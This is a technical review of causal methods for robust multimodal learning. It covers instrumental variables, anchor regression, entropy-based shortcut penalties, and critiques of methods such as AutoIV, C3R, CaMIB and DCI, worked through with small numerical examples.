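*Auto IV* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an airline that wants to know how its prices affect sales. A conference raises both, so higher prices can appear to increase sales in past data. The airline can correct this mistake by using fuel costs as an instrument, because they affect prices but have no other connection with demand.

Call the input feature $X$, the label $Y$ and the unobserved confounder $U$. A variable $Z$ is a valid instrument if it meets three conditions:

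- Relevance: $Z$ carries information about $X$.
- Independence: $Z$ is independent of $U$.
- Exclusion: $Z$ affects $Y$ only through $X$. Once $X$ and $U$ are both fixed, $Z$ and $Y$ are independent, or $Z\perp Y\mid (X,U)$.

Two-stage least squares is the standard way to use an instrument. The first stage predicts $X$ from $Z$ by linear regression, and the second regresses $Y$ on these predictions instead of on $X$. The predictions contain only the variation in $X$ that came from $Z$, so the confounder cannot distort the result.

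For example, let $Z$ and $U$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $X=Z+U$ and $Y=X+U$. The true effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1. Ordinary regression gives $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(X)=3/2$, because the estimate includes part of $U$'s effect on $Y$. With $Z$ as the instrument, the first stage gives $Z$ as the predicted value of $X$, and the second stage regresses $Y$ on that prediction, which gives $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(Z)=1$.

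For any candidate instrument $W$ in this example, the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(W,X)}=1+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,U)}{\mathrm{Cov}(W,X)}.$$

The last term is the bias, which is zero only if $W$ is uncorrelated with the confounder. If $W$ is $X$ itself, the bias is 1/2 and the estimate is again 1.5.

Correcting the coefficient makes predictions less accurate on the training distribution but more stable elsewhere. The uncorrected prediction of $Y$, $1.5X$, has a mean squared error of 0.5 in training, compared with 1 for the corrected prediction, $X$. If the confounder's direct effect reverses at a new site, so that $Y=X-U$, the uncorrected prediction's error rises to 2.5, while the corrected prediction's error stays at 1.

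An instrument corrects the weight on a feature but does not change the feature itself. Here $X$ still contains $U$, so raising $U$ by 1 raises the corrected prediction by 1 rather than 1.5. If a feature has no effect on the label, a valid instrument gives it a weight of zero. Suppose the people recording the sentiment clips had told a random half of the speakers to smile. The instruction would change how often people smiled, it would be unrelated to their opinions, and it would not change the sentiment labels if smiling has no effect on them. Two-stage least squares would then give the smile no weight. But a linear model needs at least as many instruments as features to correct, so a fused representation with 128 dimensions would need at least 128.

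### Anchor regression: robustness without a valid instrument

Valid instruments are rare, and a prediction method may not need one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced an alternative with weaker requirements in *Anchor regression* (2018). An anchor is an observed variable that nothing else in the system causes. Like an instrument, it can affect the input, but it can also directly affect the label and the hidden confounders, which an instrument must not do (*Distributional Anchor Regression*, 2021). A clip's recording site could be an anchor even if different sites attract different speakers.

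Anchor regression chooses the coefficient $b$ that minimises

$$E\big[(Y-bX)^2\big]+\lambda\,E\big[(P_A(Y-bX))^2\big],$$

where $P_A$ is the best linear prediction from the anchor $A$. The penalty is positive when the anchor can still predict the model's errors. With $\lambda=0$, this is ordinary regression. If the anchor is also a valid instrument, the solution approaches the instrumental-variable estimate as $\lambda$ grows. With $Z$ as the anchor in the worked example, the solution is $(3+\lambda)/(2+\lambda)$, which falls from 1.5 towards 1.

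*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) also restates a theorem that gives the method a guarantee under shifts, namely that this loss equals the worst-case squared error under interventions on the anchor up to a certain size. For a single anchor with mean zero, its mean square under intervention can be at most $1+\lambda$ times the original. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) points out that this guarantee still holds when the anchor affects the label or the confounder directly, although the causal coefficient then can't be recovered from the data. The model does not need the anchor at test time.

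The best coefficient depends on the size of the expected shift. The table gives the mean squared error in the worked example as the variance of $Z$ increases.

| Coefficient | Variance 1 (training) | Variance 3 | Variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (ordinary regression) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| 1.25 (anchor regression, $\lambda=2$) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| 1 (true effect) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

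Predicting with the true effect works best only when the shift is large. *Distributional Anchor Regression* likewise notes that causal models in general often predict poorly when the shift is bounded. However, the guarantee covers only shifts that act through the anchor, so it does not cover a new site where the confounder's own effect on the label has reversed.

A vector that a network computes from a clip cannot be an anchor, because everything that affected the clip also affected the vector. Site, camera and recording date are better candidates.

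### One domain as an instrument for another

*Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) looks for instruments in other datasets. Its method, IV-DG, is for domain generalisation, which means training on several datasets (domains) to do well on an unseen one. The method assumes that the features in each domain combine a factor common to all domains, such as the shape of an animal, with a factor specific to the domain, such as the lighting. The domain-specific factor also affects the label, so it is a confounder.

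Under these assumptions, the features of domain $n$ are a valid instrument for domain $m$. They are relevant because both domains share the common factor, and they are independent of the lighting in domain $m$. Yuan and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the two-stage estimate converges to the true coefficient, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. In the worked example, the instrument would be $Z$ plus the other domain's own disturbance, and the estimate would still be 1.

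The proof requires pairs of examples, one from each domain, that have the same value of the common factor. Real datasets rarely contain such pairs. For example, a photograph of one dog and a drawing of another have no natural link. IV-DG therefore pairs examples that have the same label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they lack true triples of instrument, input and outcome, but argue that neural networks can still learn a stable relationship.

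Pairing by label breaks the independence condition, because the label depends on the confounder. The paper does not calculate the effect, but the worked example can be used to do so. If each example in domain $m$ gets a random partner with exactly the same value of $Y$, the two inputs share only that value. The estimate becomes $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=5/3$, which is further from the truth than the 1.5 from ordinary regression. The partner's domain does not matter as long as the partner's features have a linear relation to the label.

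The neural version has a related problem. In its first stage, a separate network for each additional domain learns to make that domain's features match those of domain 1, class by class. The second stage trains the classifier on the matched features. Yuan and colleagues use the example of one domain with bright dogs and dark cats and another with dark dogs and bright cats. If the features of domain 1 encode brightness and the matching is perfect, the features of the second domain's bright cats end up looking like those of domain 1's dark cats. The classifier is then trained on the same link between brightness and species as if it had seen only domain 1. Any improvement in practice must come from pretraining on the mixed domains, imperfect matching, or some other effect of the training procedure.

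### Why data alone cannot identify an instrument

Suppose a network receives two independent measurements, $O_1$ and $O_2$, each with variance 1. It fuses them into $X=O_1+O_2$, and the label is $Y=O_1+2O_2$. One explanation is that $O_2$ is the confounder and $Y=X+O_2$, in which case $O_1$ is a valid instrument and the effect of $X$ is 1. Another is that $O_1$ is the confounder and $Y=2X-O_1$, in which case $O_2$ is a valid instrument and the effect is 2.

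Both explanations imply exactly the same data. A method that learns its instrument from inputs and labels must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Lin and colleagues used a similar pair of worlds to show that pooled data cannot reveal which cues are invariant. Here too, the method needs outside information or an assumption that happens to be right.

Even when a specific instrument is proposed, the data may not show whether it is valid. In the linear example, the errors $Y-bX$ are always uncorrelated with the candidate used to estimate $b$, whether or not that candidate is valid. If two candidates give different estimates and the effect is the same for everyone, at least one candidate must be invalid, but the difference doesn't show which.

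When $X$ has only a few possible values, some invalid instruments can be detected, because every valid instrument must satisfy an inequality derived by Judea Pearl. Suppose 80% of cases have $X=x$ and a negative label when the instrument is 0, and 80% have $X=x$ and a positive label when it is 1. At least 60% of cases would then have $X=x$ under both settings but change label, which is impossible if the instrument is independent of the confounder and affects the label only through $X$.

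*Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (Gunsilius, 2018) proved Pearl's conjecture that instrument validity cannot be tested in the most general model when the input is continuous. If the input $X$ has a continuous distribution for almost every value of the instrument, and the functions linking the variables are unrestricted, a model with a valid instrument can generate any observed distribution. No test can then be more likely to reject an invalid instrument than a valid one, even with infinite data.

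The proof uses very irregular functions, which modest restrictions rule out. If the relationships are smooth enough, a tiny change in a valid instrument cannot make $X$ and $Y$ jump. If they are increasing, raising the instrument cannot lower either variable. Gunsilius shows that these restrictions make validity testable in principle, but expects practical tests based on them alone to be weak. The continuous case is the relevant one here because multimodal features are usually continuous vectors.

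### What AutoIV assumes

*Auto IV* (Yuan et al.) learns an instrument from a set of observed variables, the candidates, and assumes that all of them are independent of the unobserved confounder. Any function of the candidates then meets the independence condition. The remaining task is to separate the information that affects the outcome directly from the information that affects it only through the input.

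AutoIV trains two representations of the candidates. The instrument representation should be informative about $X$ but not about $Y$ once $X$ is known. The other, which represents observed confounders, should be informative about both $X$ and $Y$. A further term reduces the information that the two representations share.

The term for exclusion is

$$L_{ZY}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\omega_{ij}\big[\log q(y_i\mid z_i)-\log q(y_j\mid z_i)\big].$$

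Here $q$ is a network that predicts the outcome from the instrument $z_i$. The bracket compares the likelihood of example $i$'s actual outcome with that of another example's outcome. If the instrument is uninformative, the two likelihoods are about equal on average. The weight $\omega_{ij}$ is larger when examples $i$ and $j$ have similar inputs, so the comparison roughly holds $X$ fixed.

Because $U$ is unobserved, this term targets $Z\perp Y\mid X$ instead of $Z\perp Y\mid (X,U)$. With confounding, valid instruments generally fail this replacement condition, which Yuan and colleagues call stricter. In the worked example, $Y=2X-Z$, so $X$ and the valid instrument $Z$ together determine $Y$ exactly. The only combinations of $Z$ and $U$ that meet the replacement condition are multiples of $X$, which give the biased estimate of 1.5 again. AutoIV avoids that outcome because its candidates contain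 no information about $U$.

Yuan and colleagues tested AutoIV on simulated data in which the input is the sum of an instrument, a confounder and a small noise variable. When the true relationship was an absolute-value function, an ordinary neural network had a mean squared error of 2.38. Two-stage neural regression had an error of 1.99 with the true instruments and 0.50 with those AutoIV produced, even after the researchers had removed the true instruments from the candidates. However, the candidates still included the noise variable, which is a valid but weak instrument because it affects the input, is independent of the confounder and has no direct effect on the outcome. The experiment therefore shows that AutoIV can make good use of such candidates, but not that it can create an instrument from confounded data.

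Multimodal methods drop the assumption about the candidates and compute the instrument from the full input. Some use a version of AutoIV's replacement condition, and another minimises the instrument's total dependence on the label. The table compares three candidates in the worked example. All three are relevant, and they meet the true exclusion condition because $X$ and $U$ together determine $Y$.

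| Candidate | Independent of the confounder? | Independent of $Y$ given $X$? | Independent of $Y$ overall? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| $X$ | No | Yes | No | 1.5 |
| $2Z-U$ | No | No | Yes | 0 |

The valid instrument fails both replacement tests, and each test accepts an invalid candidate. The checks on this example and on the one with the words and the smile do not come from the papers that propose the three multimodal methods below.

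### C3R: attention over the modalities

*Towards the Causal Complete Cause of Multi-Modal Representation Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a penalty called C3R that can be added to many multimodal models. The penalty is meant to produce a representation that is both sufficient and necessary for the label. In the paper's example of recognising ducks, a flat bill is both. A duck's feet are sufficient but not necessary, since they may be hidden when it is swimming, and wings are necessary but not sufficient, since other birds have them.

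C3R computes its instrument $V$ by self-attention, an operation that replaces each modality's features with a weighted average over all the modalities. For modality $i$,

$$V_i=\sum_{j}\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(s_{ik})}\,X_jW_V,\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{g_i\cdot r_j}{\sqrt d}-\alpha\,\|g_i-r_j\|^2.$$

The vectors $g_i=X_iW_Q$ and $r_j=X_jW_K$ are learned $d$-dimensional projections of the features. The distance term, weighted by $\alpha$, reduces the influence of modalities whose projections are far apart.

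Wang and colleagues state as a theorem that $V$ is informative about the representation, independent of the non-causal factors, and related to the label only through the causal factors. But the theorem places no condition on the projection matrices, and it is false for some of them. Suppose the text feature encodes the words as +1 or −1 and the video feature encodes the smile in the same way. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are zero and $W_V$ leaves the features unchanged, $V$ is the average of the two cues. $V$ is then +1 only when the speaker is smiling, so it is not independent of the smile. With other matrices, a modality can attend almost entirely to its own features, so that $V$ nearly copies the input.

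Training could in principle find better matrices, but the instrument loss does not favour them. This loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) that pulls the model's features towards $V$, and it is zero when both contain the smile. The distance term favours agreement between modalities, which is not evidence of causation. If a smile and a bright tone always occur together and the words contradict them, the smile and the tone will reinforce each other.

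C3R also has an identification theorem, which is meant to show how to calculate causal completeness from observed data despite confounding. Writing $H$ for the representation, $c$ for a value that gives the right label $y$ and $\bar c$ for one that does not, the formula is

$$C^3(H)=\int\big[P(y\mid H=c,V=v)-P(y\mid H=\bar c,V=v)\big]\,P(v)\,dv.$$

This has the form of backdoor adjustment, with $V$ as the confounder. Adjusting for a confounder removes bias, but adjusting for an instrument can increase it. In the worked example, holding $Z$ fixed leaves only the variation in $X$ that comes from $U$, and the estimated effect rises from 1.5 to 2.

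The theorem assumes that $P(Y\mid H,V)\approx P(Y\mid H)$. If this holds exactly, $V$ drops out of the formula, which reduces to $P(y\mid c)-P(y\mid\bar c)$, the ordinary association between features and label with no correction for confounding. It is also unclear what effect the formula is supposed to measure, because Wang and colleagues first draw a causal graph in which the label causes the relevant features, then reverse the arrow to describe learning. An instrument is used to estimate the effect of features on a label, and reversing the arrow does not create such an effect.

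The full C3R objective has two further terms. One counts how often the model predicts the wrong label from its features, plus how often it still predicts the original label from altered features that should change it. The other keeps the altered features close to the originals. C3R alters the features with a gradient step, but the step in the printed formula lowers the loss on the true label, so its sign appears to be reversed. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the overall risk can grow between training and test data, but the bound assumes both come from the same distribution, so it does not cover cases where the shortcut's correlation changes.

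### CaMIB: pulling the causal branch towards an attention vector

In CaMIB, Jiang and colleagues use a similar attention formula without the distance term. They apply attention over every token (position in the sequence) of every modality, then sum the results across modalities at each position to get the instrument $V$. A learned mask splits the fused features into a causal branch $Z_c$ and a shortcut branch $Z_s$, and the instrument term is the squared distance $\|Z_c-V\|^2$. The model predicts the label from $Z_c$, while other losses are meant to make $Z_s$ uninformative.

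This approach has some logic, but it depends on $V$ being a valid instrument. If $V$ were valid and $Z_c$ matched it, predicting the label from $Z_c$ would resemble the second stage of two-stage least squares.

Jiang and colleagues argue that it is by examining how training changes the attention scores. They derive

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=\alpha_{ij}\Big\langle\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat V_i},\,v_j-\hat V_i\Big\rangle,$$

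where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, $v_j$ is the content of token $j$, and $\hat V_i$ is the weighted average for token $i$. The derivative is correct. It means that training increases attention to tokens that reduce the loss. From this they conclude that attention to causal features grows, attention to shortcuts shrinks, and the three conditions on an instrument hold.

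The conclusion does not follow, because shortcuts also reduce the loss, not only causal features. In the pooled training data from the first example, the smile is the better predictor, so a rule that strengthens whatever reduces the training loss will tend to favour the smile.

The instrument also has no independent source of information about the label. In CaMIB's objective, the attention vector $V$ appears only in the squared-distance term, so the attention matrices receive no other training signal. Jiang and colleagues show that this term pulls $V$ towards $Z_c$ as well as $Z_c$ towards $V$. If the causal branch has learned the smile, $V$ learns to reproduce it, and the distance can fall to zero without changing what the model relies on.

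Removing the instrument term made CaMIB considerably less accurate on the CMU-MOSI sentiment dataset, so the term seems useful. A pull towards a summary of all the modalities may help a model combine evidence or resist noise, and neither benefit requires a valid instrument.

### DCI: backdoor adjustment and an instrument trained with mutual information

*Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DCI, a method for visual question answering on medical scans and pathology images. DCI uses backdoor adjustment for confounders it can represent explicitly and a learned instrument for the rest.

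The adjustment formula for an image $V$, a question $Q$ and an answer $A$ is

$$P(A\mid do(V,Q))\approx\sum_{r}\sum_{t}P(r)\,P(t)\,P(A\mid V,Q,r,t),$$

where $do(V,Q)$ means setting the image and question by intervention, $r$ is a visual confounder and $t$ is a textual one. This is the standard formula with one extra assumption, that the two kinds of confounder are independent. The assumption fits poorly with the problem that Xu and colleagues describe, in which visual artefacts often accompany particular question templates.

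DCI represents the confounders with a dictionary. The visual entries are 64 typical image regions, which the method finds by clustering and updates during training. The textual entries are frequent medical concepts, including organs and symptoms. Correct answers should depend on many of these concepts, so it is unclear whether they are confounders.

Calculating the double sum would require many passes through the network, so DCI instead feeds in an average confounder, using attention weights that depend on the current image or question. But the frequencies $P(r)$ and $P(t)$ in the formula are the same for every example. Suppose a confounder has two equally common values, and the model would answer "yes" with probability 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. The adjusted probability is 0.6. If attention gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 because the first value usually accompanies this kind of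 image, the result is 0.84, the same as without any adjustment. Xu and colleagues describe the attention weights as learned estimates of the overall frequencies, but nothing in the formula makes them constant across inputs.

The adjusted image and question features together form $X$, the input to the second part of the method. A shared encoder processes the multimodal data and passes the result to two small networks. One outputs the instrument $I$ and the other outputs a vector $C$ that stands for the unobserved confounder. Using the weights that Xu and colleagues chose, the instrument loss is

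$$L_{IV}=-0.1\,\widehat{\mathrm{MI}}(I;X)+0.1\,\widehat{\mathrm{MI}}(I;C)+0.05\,\widehat{\mathrm{MI}}(I;A),$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{MI}}$ is an estimate of mutual information. The terms are supposed to enforce relevance, independence and exclusion respectively. A further network then turns $I$ into the features from which DCI decodes the answer.

The independence term protects the model only if $C$ is the confounder. Xu and colleagues recognise that extracting $I$ and $C$ from the same source could make them dependent, and the term addresses that. But $C$ appears in no other part of the loss, so training never requires it to affect the features or the answer. A $C$ that is constant across examples has zero mutual information with $I$ and so satisfies the term, while the real confounder remains in the instrument. AutoIV at least trains its confounder representation to be informative about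 both the input and the outcome.

The relevance term pulls $I$ towards a copy of $X$, which would return the biased estimate of 1.5 in the worked example, and this could happen even if $C$ were the true confounder. A copy of $X$ would share 0.5 bits with $U$ and about 1.7 bits with $Y$, but its mutual information with a continuous $X$ has no upper limit. A practical estimator would return a finite number, so the outcome would depend on the estimator and the weights. Xu and colleagues also describe the relevance term as maximising a lower bound on mutual information, but the formula they print has the same form as the upper bound in the other two terms, with the sign reversed. Raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the mutual information rises.

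The exclusion term penalises the wrong dependence. Xu and colleagues correctly state exclusion as $I\perp A\mid (X,C)$, but their loss minimises the total mutual information between $I$ and $A$. A valid instrument changes the features, so it should be informative about the answer whenever the features affect the answer. In the worked example, the valid instrument $Z$ has a correlation of 0.45 with $Y$, so the term penalises it. The term is lower for $2Z-U$, which is correlated with $X$ but independent of $Y$ because its two routes to $Y$ cancel exactly. Using $2Z-U$ as the instrument leads to the conclusion that $X$ has no effect.

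This term also conflicts with the rest of DCI. The decoder receives only what passes through $I$, so if $I$ had no information about the answer, the decoder could only guess from the overall answer frequencies. The ordinary prediction loss favors keeping that information in $I$, and its weight is 1, compared with 0.05 for the exclusion term. Training will therefore tend to keep cues in $I$ that predict the training answers well, whether they are medical evidence or shortcuts.

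## Entropy penalties and the split into causal and shortcut features

Besides its instrument, CaMIB uses an entropy penalty to separate causal features from shortcuts. This penalty requires neither an instrument nor environments. It makes predictions from CaMIB's shortcut branch less certain, while other methods use entropy penalties to make a shortcut model's output more certain. Still others increase "functional entropy", which measures how strongly predictions change with the input rather than how uncertain they are.

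### CaMIB's mask and losses

CaMIB fuses the modalities into one representation, $Z_m$. A small network then gives each element of $Z_m$ a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the element is causal. These numbers form a mask $M_c$, which produces the two branches:

$$Z_c=M_c\odot Z_m,\qquad Z_s=(1-M_c)\odot Z_m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Nobody tells the network which elements are causal, so the training losses have to determine the split.

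One loss trains the causal branch $Z_c$ to predict the label. A uniformity loss pushes the predictions from the shortcut branch $Z_s$ towards equal probabilities for all $K$ classes. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction $p$ and the uniform distribution $u$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log\frac{p_k}{1/K}=\log K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k=\log K-H(p).$$

Since $\log K$ is constant, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the entropy $H(p)$. With two classes, the loss is zero for a 50/50 prediction and $1-0.61=0.39$ bits for an 85/15 prediction. For continuous labels, CaMIB replaces the uniform distribution with a wide Gaussian centred on zero, so the loss is no longer a constant minus the entropy.

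A recombination loss adds the causal vector of clip $n$ to the shortcut vector of another clip $k$, $z'=z_c^{(n)}+z_s^{(k)}$, and trains the model to predict the label of clip $n$. Jiang and colleagues based this step on *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2021). That paper's method, CAL, uses a similar mask and losses to classify graphs such as molecules.

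Jiang and colleagues justify the design with a causal diagram in which hidden causal and shortcut factors both shape the fused representation, but only the causal factors determine the label. Shortcuts can therefore influence predictions directly, through the fused representation, or indirectly, through their correlation with the causal factors. Predicting from $Z_c$ alone should remove the direct influence. CaMIB also pairs each causal vector with shortcut vectors from other clips to make the branches independent, which should remove the indirect influence. The uniformity loss should ensure that the task cannot be solved reliably from $Z_s$.

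The diagram shows a problem with this argument. If shortcut factors correlate with the causal factors, and the causal factors determine the label, then the shortcut factors predict the label in the training data. The uniformity loss would therefore penalise a branch that contained them, because that branch would be informative about the label.

### Which branch gets the smile?

The following test of CaMIB's losses and the later calculations with the words and the smile are this report's own analysis. In the pooled training data, the smile agrees with the label on 85% of clips, and the words agree with it on 75%. The table gives the three losses in bits for different splits, assuming that every classifier outputs the correct probabilities for the cues it receives.

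| Causal branch | Shortcut branch | Prediction loss | Uniformity loss | Recombination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Smile | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Smile | Words | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Words and smile | Nothing | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

The intended split, in the first row, has the highest loss in every column, and putting both cues in the causal branch gives the lowest. No choice of positive weights on these losses therefore makes the intended split optimal. The instrument term does not change this, because the instrument can learn to match whatever the causal branch contains.

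Sui and colleagues argue that the causal branch won't absorb the whole input, because the causal part of a graph has more mutual information with the label than the full graph, which also contains noise and trivial patterns. But discarding part of an input can never increase its mutual information with the label. In the example, the words carry 0.19 bits about the label, and the words and smile together carry 0.49. A smaller input can help a model that learns from limited data, but not because it contains more information about the label.

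The uniformity loss can also reach zero whatever the shortcut branch contains. In CAL, that branch has its own classifier, which is trained only to give uniform output and can do so by ignoring its input. The same is true of CaMIB unless its two branches share a classifier. The shortcut branch could then contain the smile without raising the loss, but the smile could also remain in the causal branch, because the mask only rescales features. If the mask multiplies a smile feature of ±1 by 0.1, the causal branch contains ±0.1, and the next layer can multiply it by ten.

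CaMIB's first stage may make matters worse. To filter out noise, it compresses each modality with an information bottleneck before fusing them. The bottleneck minimises $I(X;Z)-\beta I(Z;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, $X$ is the modality's input, $Z$ is its compressed version, $Y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets the importance of prediction. For a two-valued cue that agrees with the label a fraction $q$ of the time, an ideal bottleneck discards the cue completely unless $\beta$ exceeds $1/(2q-1)^2$. This threshold is about 2 for the smile and 4 for the words, so with $\beta=3$ the bottleneck would keep the smile and discard the words.

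### What recombination can break

Recombination breaks the link between the label and the features in the shortcut branch. If the split has already put the smile in that branch, each recombined clip gets its smile from another clip chosen at random, so the smile agrees with the label only half the time. A classifier trained on these clips learns to ignore the smile. This intervention is useful, but it depends on a correct split.

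If the branches are swapped, so that the smile is in the causal branch and the words are in the shortcut branch, recombination does the opposite. Each clip keeps its own smile, which still agrees with the label 85% of the time, while the words' agreement falls from 75% to 50%. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved this for graph methods that recombine parts of different inputs, and illustrated it with the same agreement rates, in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* If both cues are in the causal branch, recombination leaves both agreement rates unchanged.

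Experiments with graphs fit this account. Sui and colleagues created a dataset in which each graph's label is the type of one of its subgraphs, which therefore predicts the label perfectly. In the most biased version, 90% of graphs in the "House" class also contained a tree. CAL raised a standard graph network's accuracy on unbiased test data from 86.0% to 93.3%, and accuracy was lower with ordered pairing than with random pairing. In this dataset, adding the tree cannot improve the predictions of a causal branch that has learned the right subgraph.

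Chen and colleagues tested CAL on graphs where the lasting cue was imperfect. When the correlation strength was 0.8 for the lasting cue and 0.9 for the shortcut, CAL scored 51.6% under a distribution shift, ERM scored 51.4%, and an oracle scored 84.3%. When the shortcut's strength was only 0.6, CAL and ERM both scored about 77%. CAL gave no clear benefit over ERM in either case.

Chen and colleagues also proved that pooled graph data are not always enough to identify the invariant cue, much as Lin and colleagues did for other data. To rule out the ambiguous cases, Chen and colleagues propose assuming that the same cue is stronger in every training environment. This assumption is not enough by itself. In both worlds that Lin and colleagues compared, the smile is stronger than the words in every environment, but it is the shortcut in one world and the invariant cue in the other.

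### Functional entropy: reacting to every modality

Gat, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers*, start from the observation that ordinary regularisation favours simple functions, and that a simple function may ignore a whole modality. Their penalty encourages the model to react to all of them. It uses the functional entropy of a non-negative function $f$ under a probability distribution $\mu$:

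$$\mathrm{Ent}_\mu(f)=\int f\log f\,d\mu-\Big(\int f\,d\mu\Big)\log\Big(\int f\,d\mu\Big).$$

The functional entropy is zero only when $f$ is constant. For each training example $x$, Gat and colleagues let $\mu$ be a Gaussian centred on $x$, and let $f(z)$ be the cross-entropy between the model's predictions for a noisy input $z$ and for $x$ itself. If the noise never changes the prediction, $f$ is constant, so the functional entropy is zero.

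The logarithm of an integral is hard to estimate from samples, so they use the log-Sobolev inequality, which for a standard Gaussian is

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\mu(f)\le\frac12\int\frac{\|\nabla f(z)\|^2}{f(z)}\,d\mu(z).$$

The integral on the right is the functional Fisher information, which depends on how steeply $f$ changes with the input. A further inequality bounds the total functional entropy by a sum over modalities. This leads to a loss that perturbs one modality at a time and holds the others fixed:

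$$\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_i\frac{1}{I_i(x)}\Big],$$

where $I_i(x)$ is the Fisher information for modality $i$.

The penalty sums the inverse of each modality's Fisher information, so neglected modalities add the most to it. If the Fisher information is 4 for one modality and 0.25 for another, the penalty before weighting is 4.25. If both are 2.125, it is 0.94. Fisher information is only an upper bound on functional entropy, so raising it does not guarantee that the entropy rises. It is still a reasonable measure of sensitivity, since it is zero when the model ignores a modality.

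But sensitivity to both modalities does not determine which one should decide. Code the smile as $s=\pm1$ and the words as $w=\pm1$. The log-odds of a prediction are the logarithm of the probability of a positive label divided by the probability of a negative one. For the best predictor on the pooled data, they are

$$1.73\,s+1.10\,w.$$

This predictor responds to both modalities but follows the smile whenever the two conflict. Swapping the coefficients gives a predictor that follows the words instead, so its accuracy is 75% in every environment. The two predictors have the same Fisher penalty, because clips with a smile and negative words are as common as clips with positive words and no smile. The ordinary loss then favours the predictor that follows the smile, at 0.51 bits against 0.60 for the other.

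The penalty can bring the two coefficients closer together, but it does not favor a larger coefficient for the words. If the coefficients were equal and the model chose at random when the features conflicted, it would be 80% accurate in training and 42.5% accurate in the test, which is better than 10% but worse than guessing.

The method suits tasks where models neglect the modality that should matter more, such as the image in visual question answering. In Gat and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, the test images are grey, so a model that has learned shape does well even if it also relies on colour. They also trained models on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats and tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. The penalty raised accuracy on this test from 79.2% to 94.7%. They treated each photograph as a single modality, so the gain cannot have come from balancing modalities.

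### Entropy terms with a question-only model

In visual question answering, researchers often know where the shortcut is, because a model that sees only the question can exploit it. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, use such a model as an adversary. It learns to predict the answer from the main model's encoding of the question, while the question encoder learns to make this difficult. The main model minimises

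$$L_{\text{VQA}}-\lambda_Q L_Q-\lambda_H\big[H(p_Q)-H(p_{VQ})\big],$$

where $L_{\text{VQA}}$ is its own loss, $L_Q$ is the adversary's loss, $p_Q$ is the adversary's prediction, and $p_{VQ}$ is the main model's prediction from image and question.

This adversary avoids CaMIB's loophole because it is trained to predict the answer, so its failure is at least some evidence that the encoding is uninformative. After training with both penalties, the adversary answered 13.9% of the training questions correctly, compared with 24.8% for a question-only model with an ordinary encoding. A new probe might recover more, since the encoder was trained specifically to make this adversary fail.

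Defeating the adversary completely would be harmful, because the model should still be able to infer from "What color is the sky?" that the answer is a colour, and probably blue. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that a large $\lambda_Q$ can remove even the information that a question asks for a colour. They introduced the entropy difference to allow a reasonable prior that sharpens once the model receives the image. If the question alone makes blue 80% likely and the image raises this to 99%, entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.08 bits. The term measures only confidence, so 99% certainty in a wrong colour would receive the same reward.

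Only the question encoder learns from the entropy difference. If the main model did too, it could satisfy the term by becoming overconfident, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues found led to overfitting. With one of their two base models, performance began to fall when $\lambda_Q$ passed about 0.2, but adding the entropy term let them use a much wider range of values.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, instead train a shortcut model first and let it contribute to the predictions during training. If $b$ is its output and $p$ is the main model's, the combined prediction is

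$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big),$$

where the softmax rescales the result into probabilities and $g(x)\ge0$ is a learned weight. Since $b$ already supplies the shortcut, the main model has less reason to learn it. At test time, the main model works alone.

This scheme fails if the main model learns the shortcut itself and sets $g$ to zero, which can happen in training. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add the penalty $\gamma H(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b))$, with weight $\gamma$, and call the result Learned-Mixin+H. The penalty *lowers* the entropy of the shortcut component, which discourages the model from setting $g$ to zero.

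In the words-and-smile example, if the shortcut model receives only the smile as input, its log-odds are $1.73\,s$. The combined model should have log-odds of $1.73\,s+1.10\,w$. The main model has to supply the difference, which depends on $g$.

| $g$ | Entropy of shortcut component | Main model's log-odds | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 bit | $1.73\,s+1.10\,w$ | 85% | 10% |
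| 1 | 0.61 bits | $1.10\,w$ | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.20 bits | $1.10\,w-1.73\,s$ | 15% | 90% |

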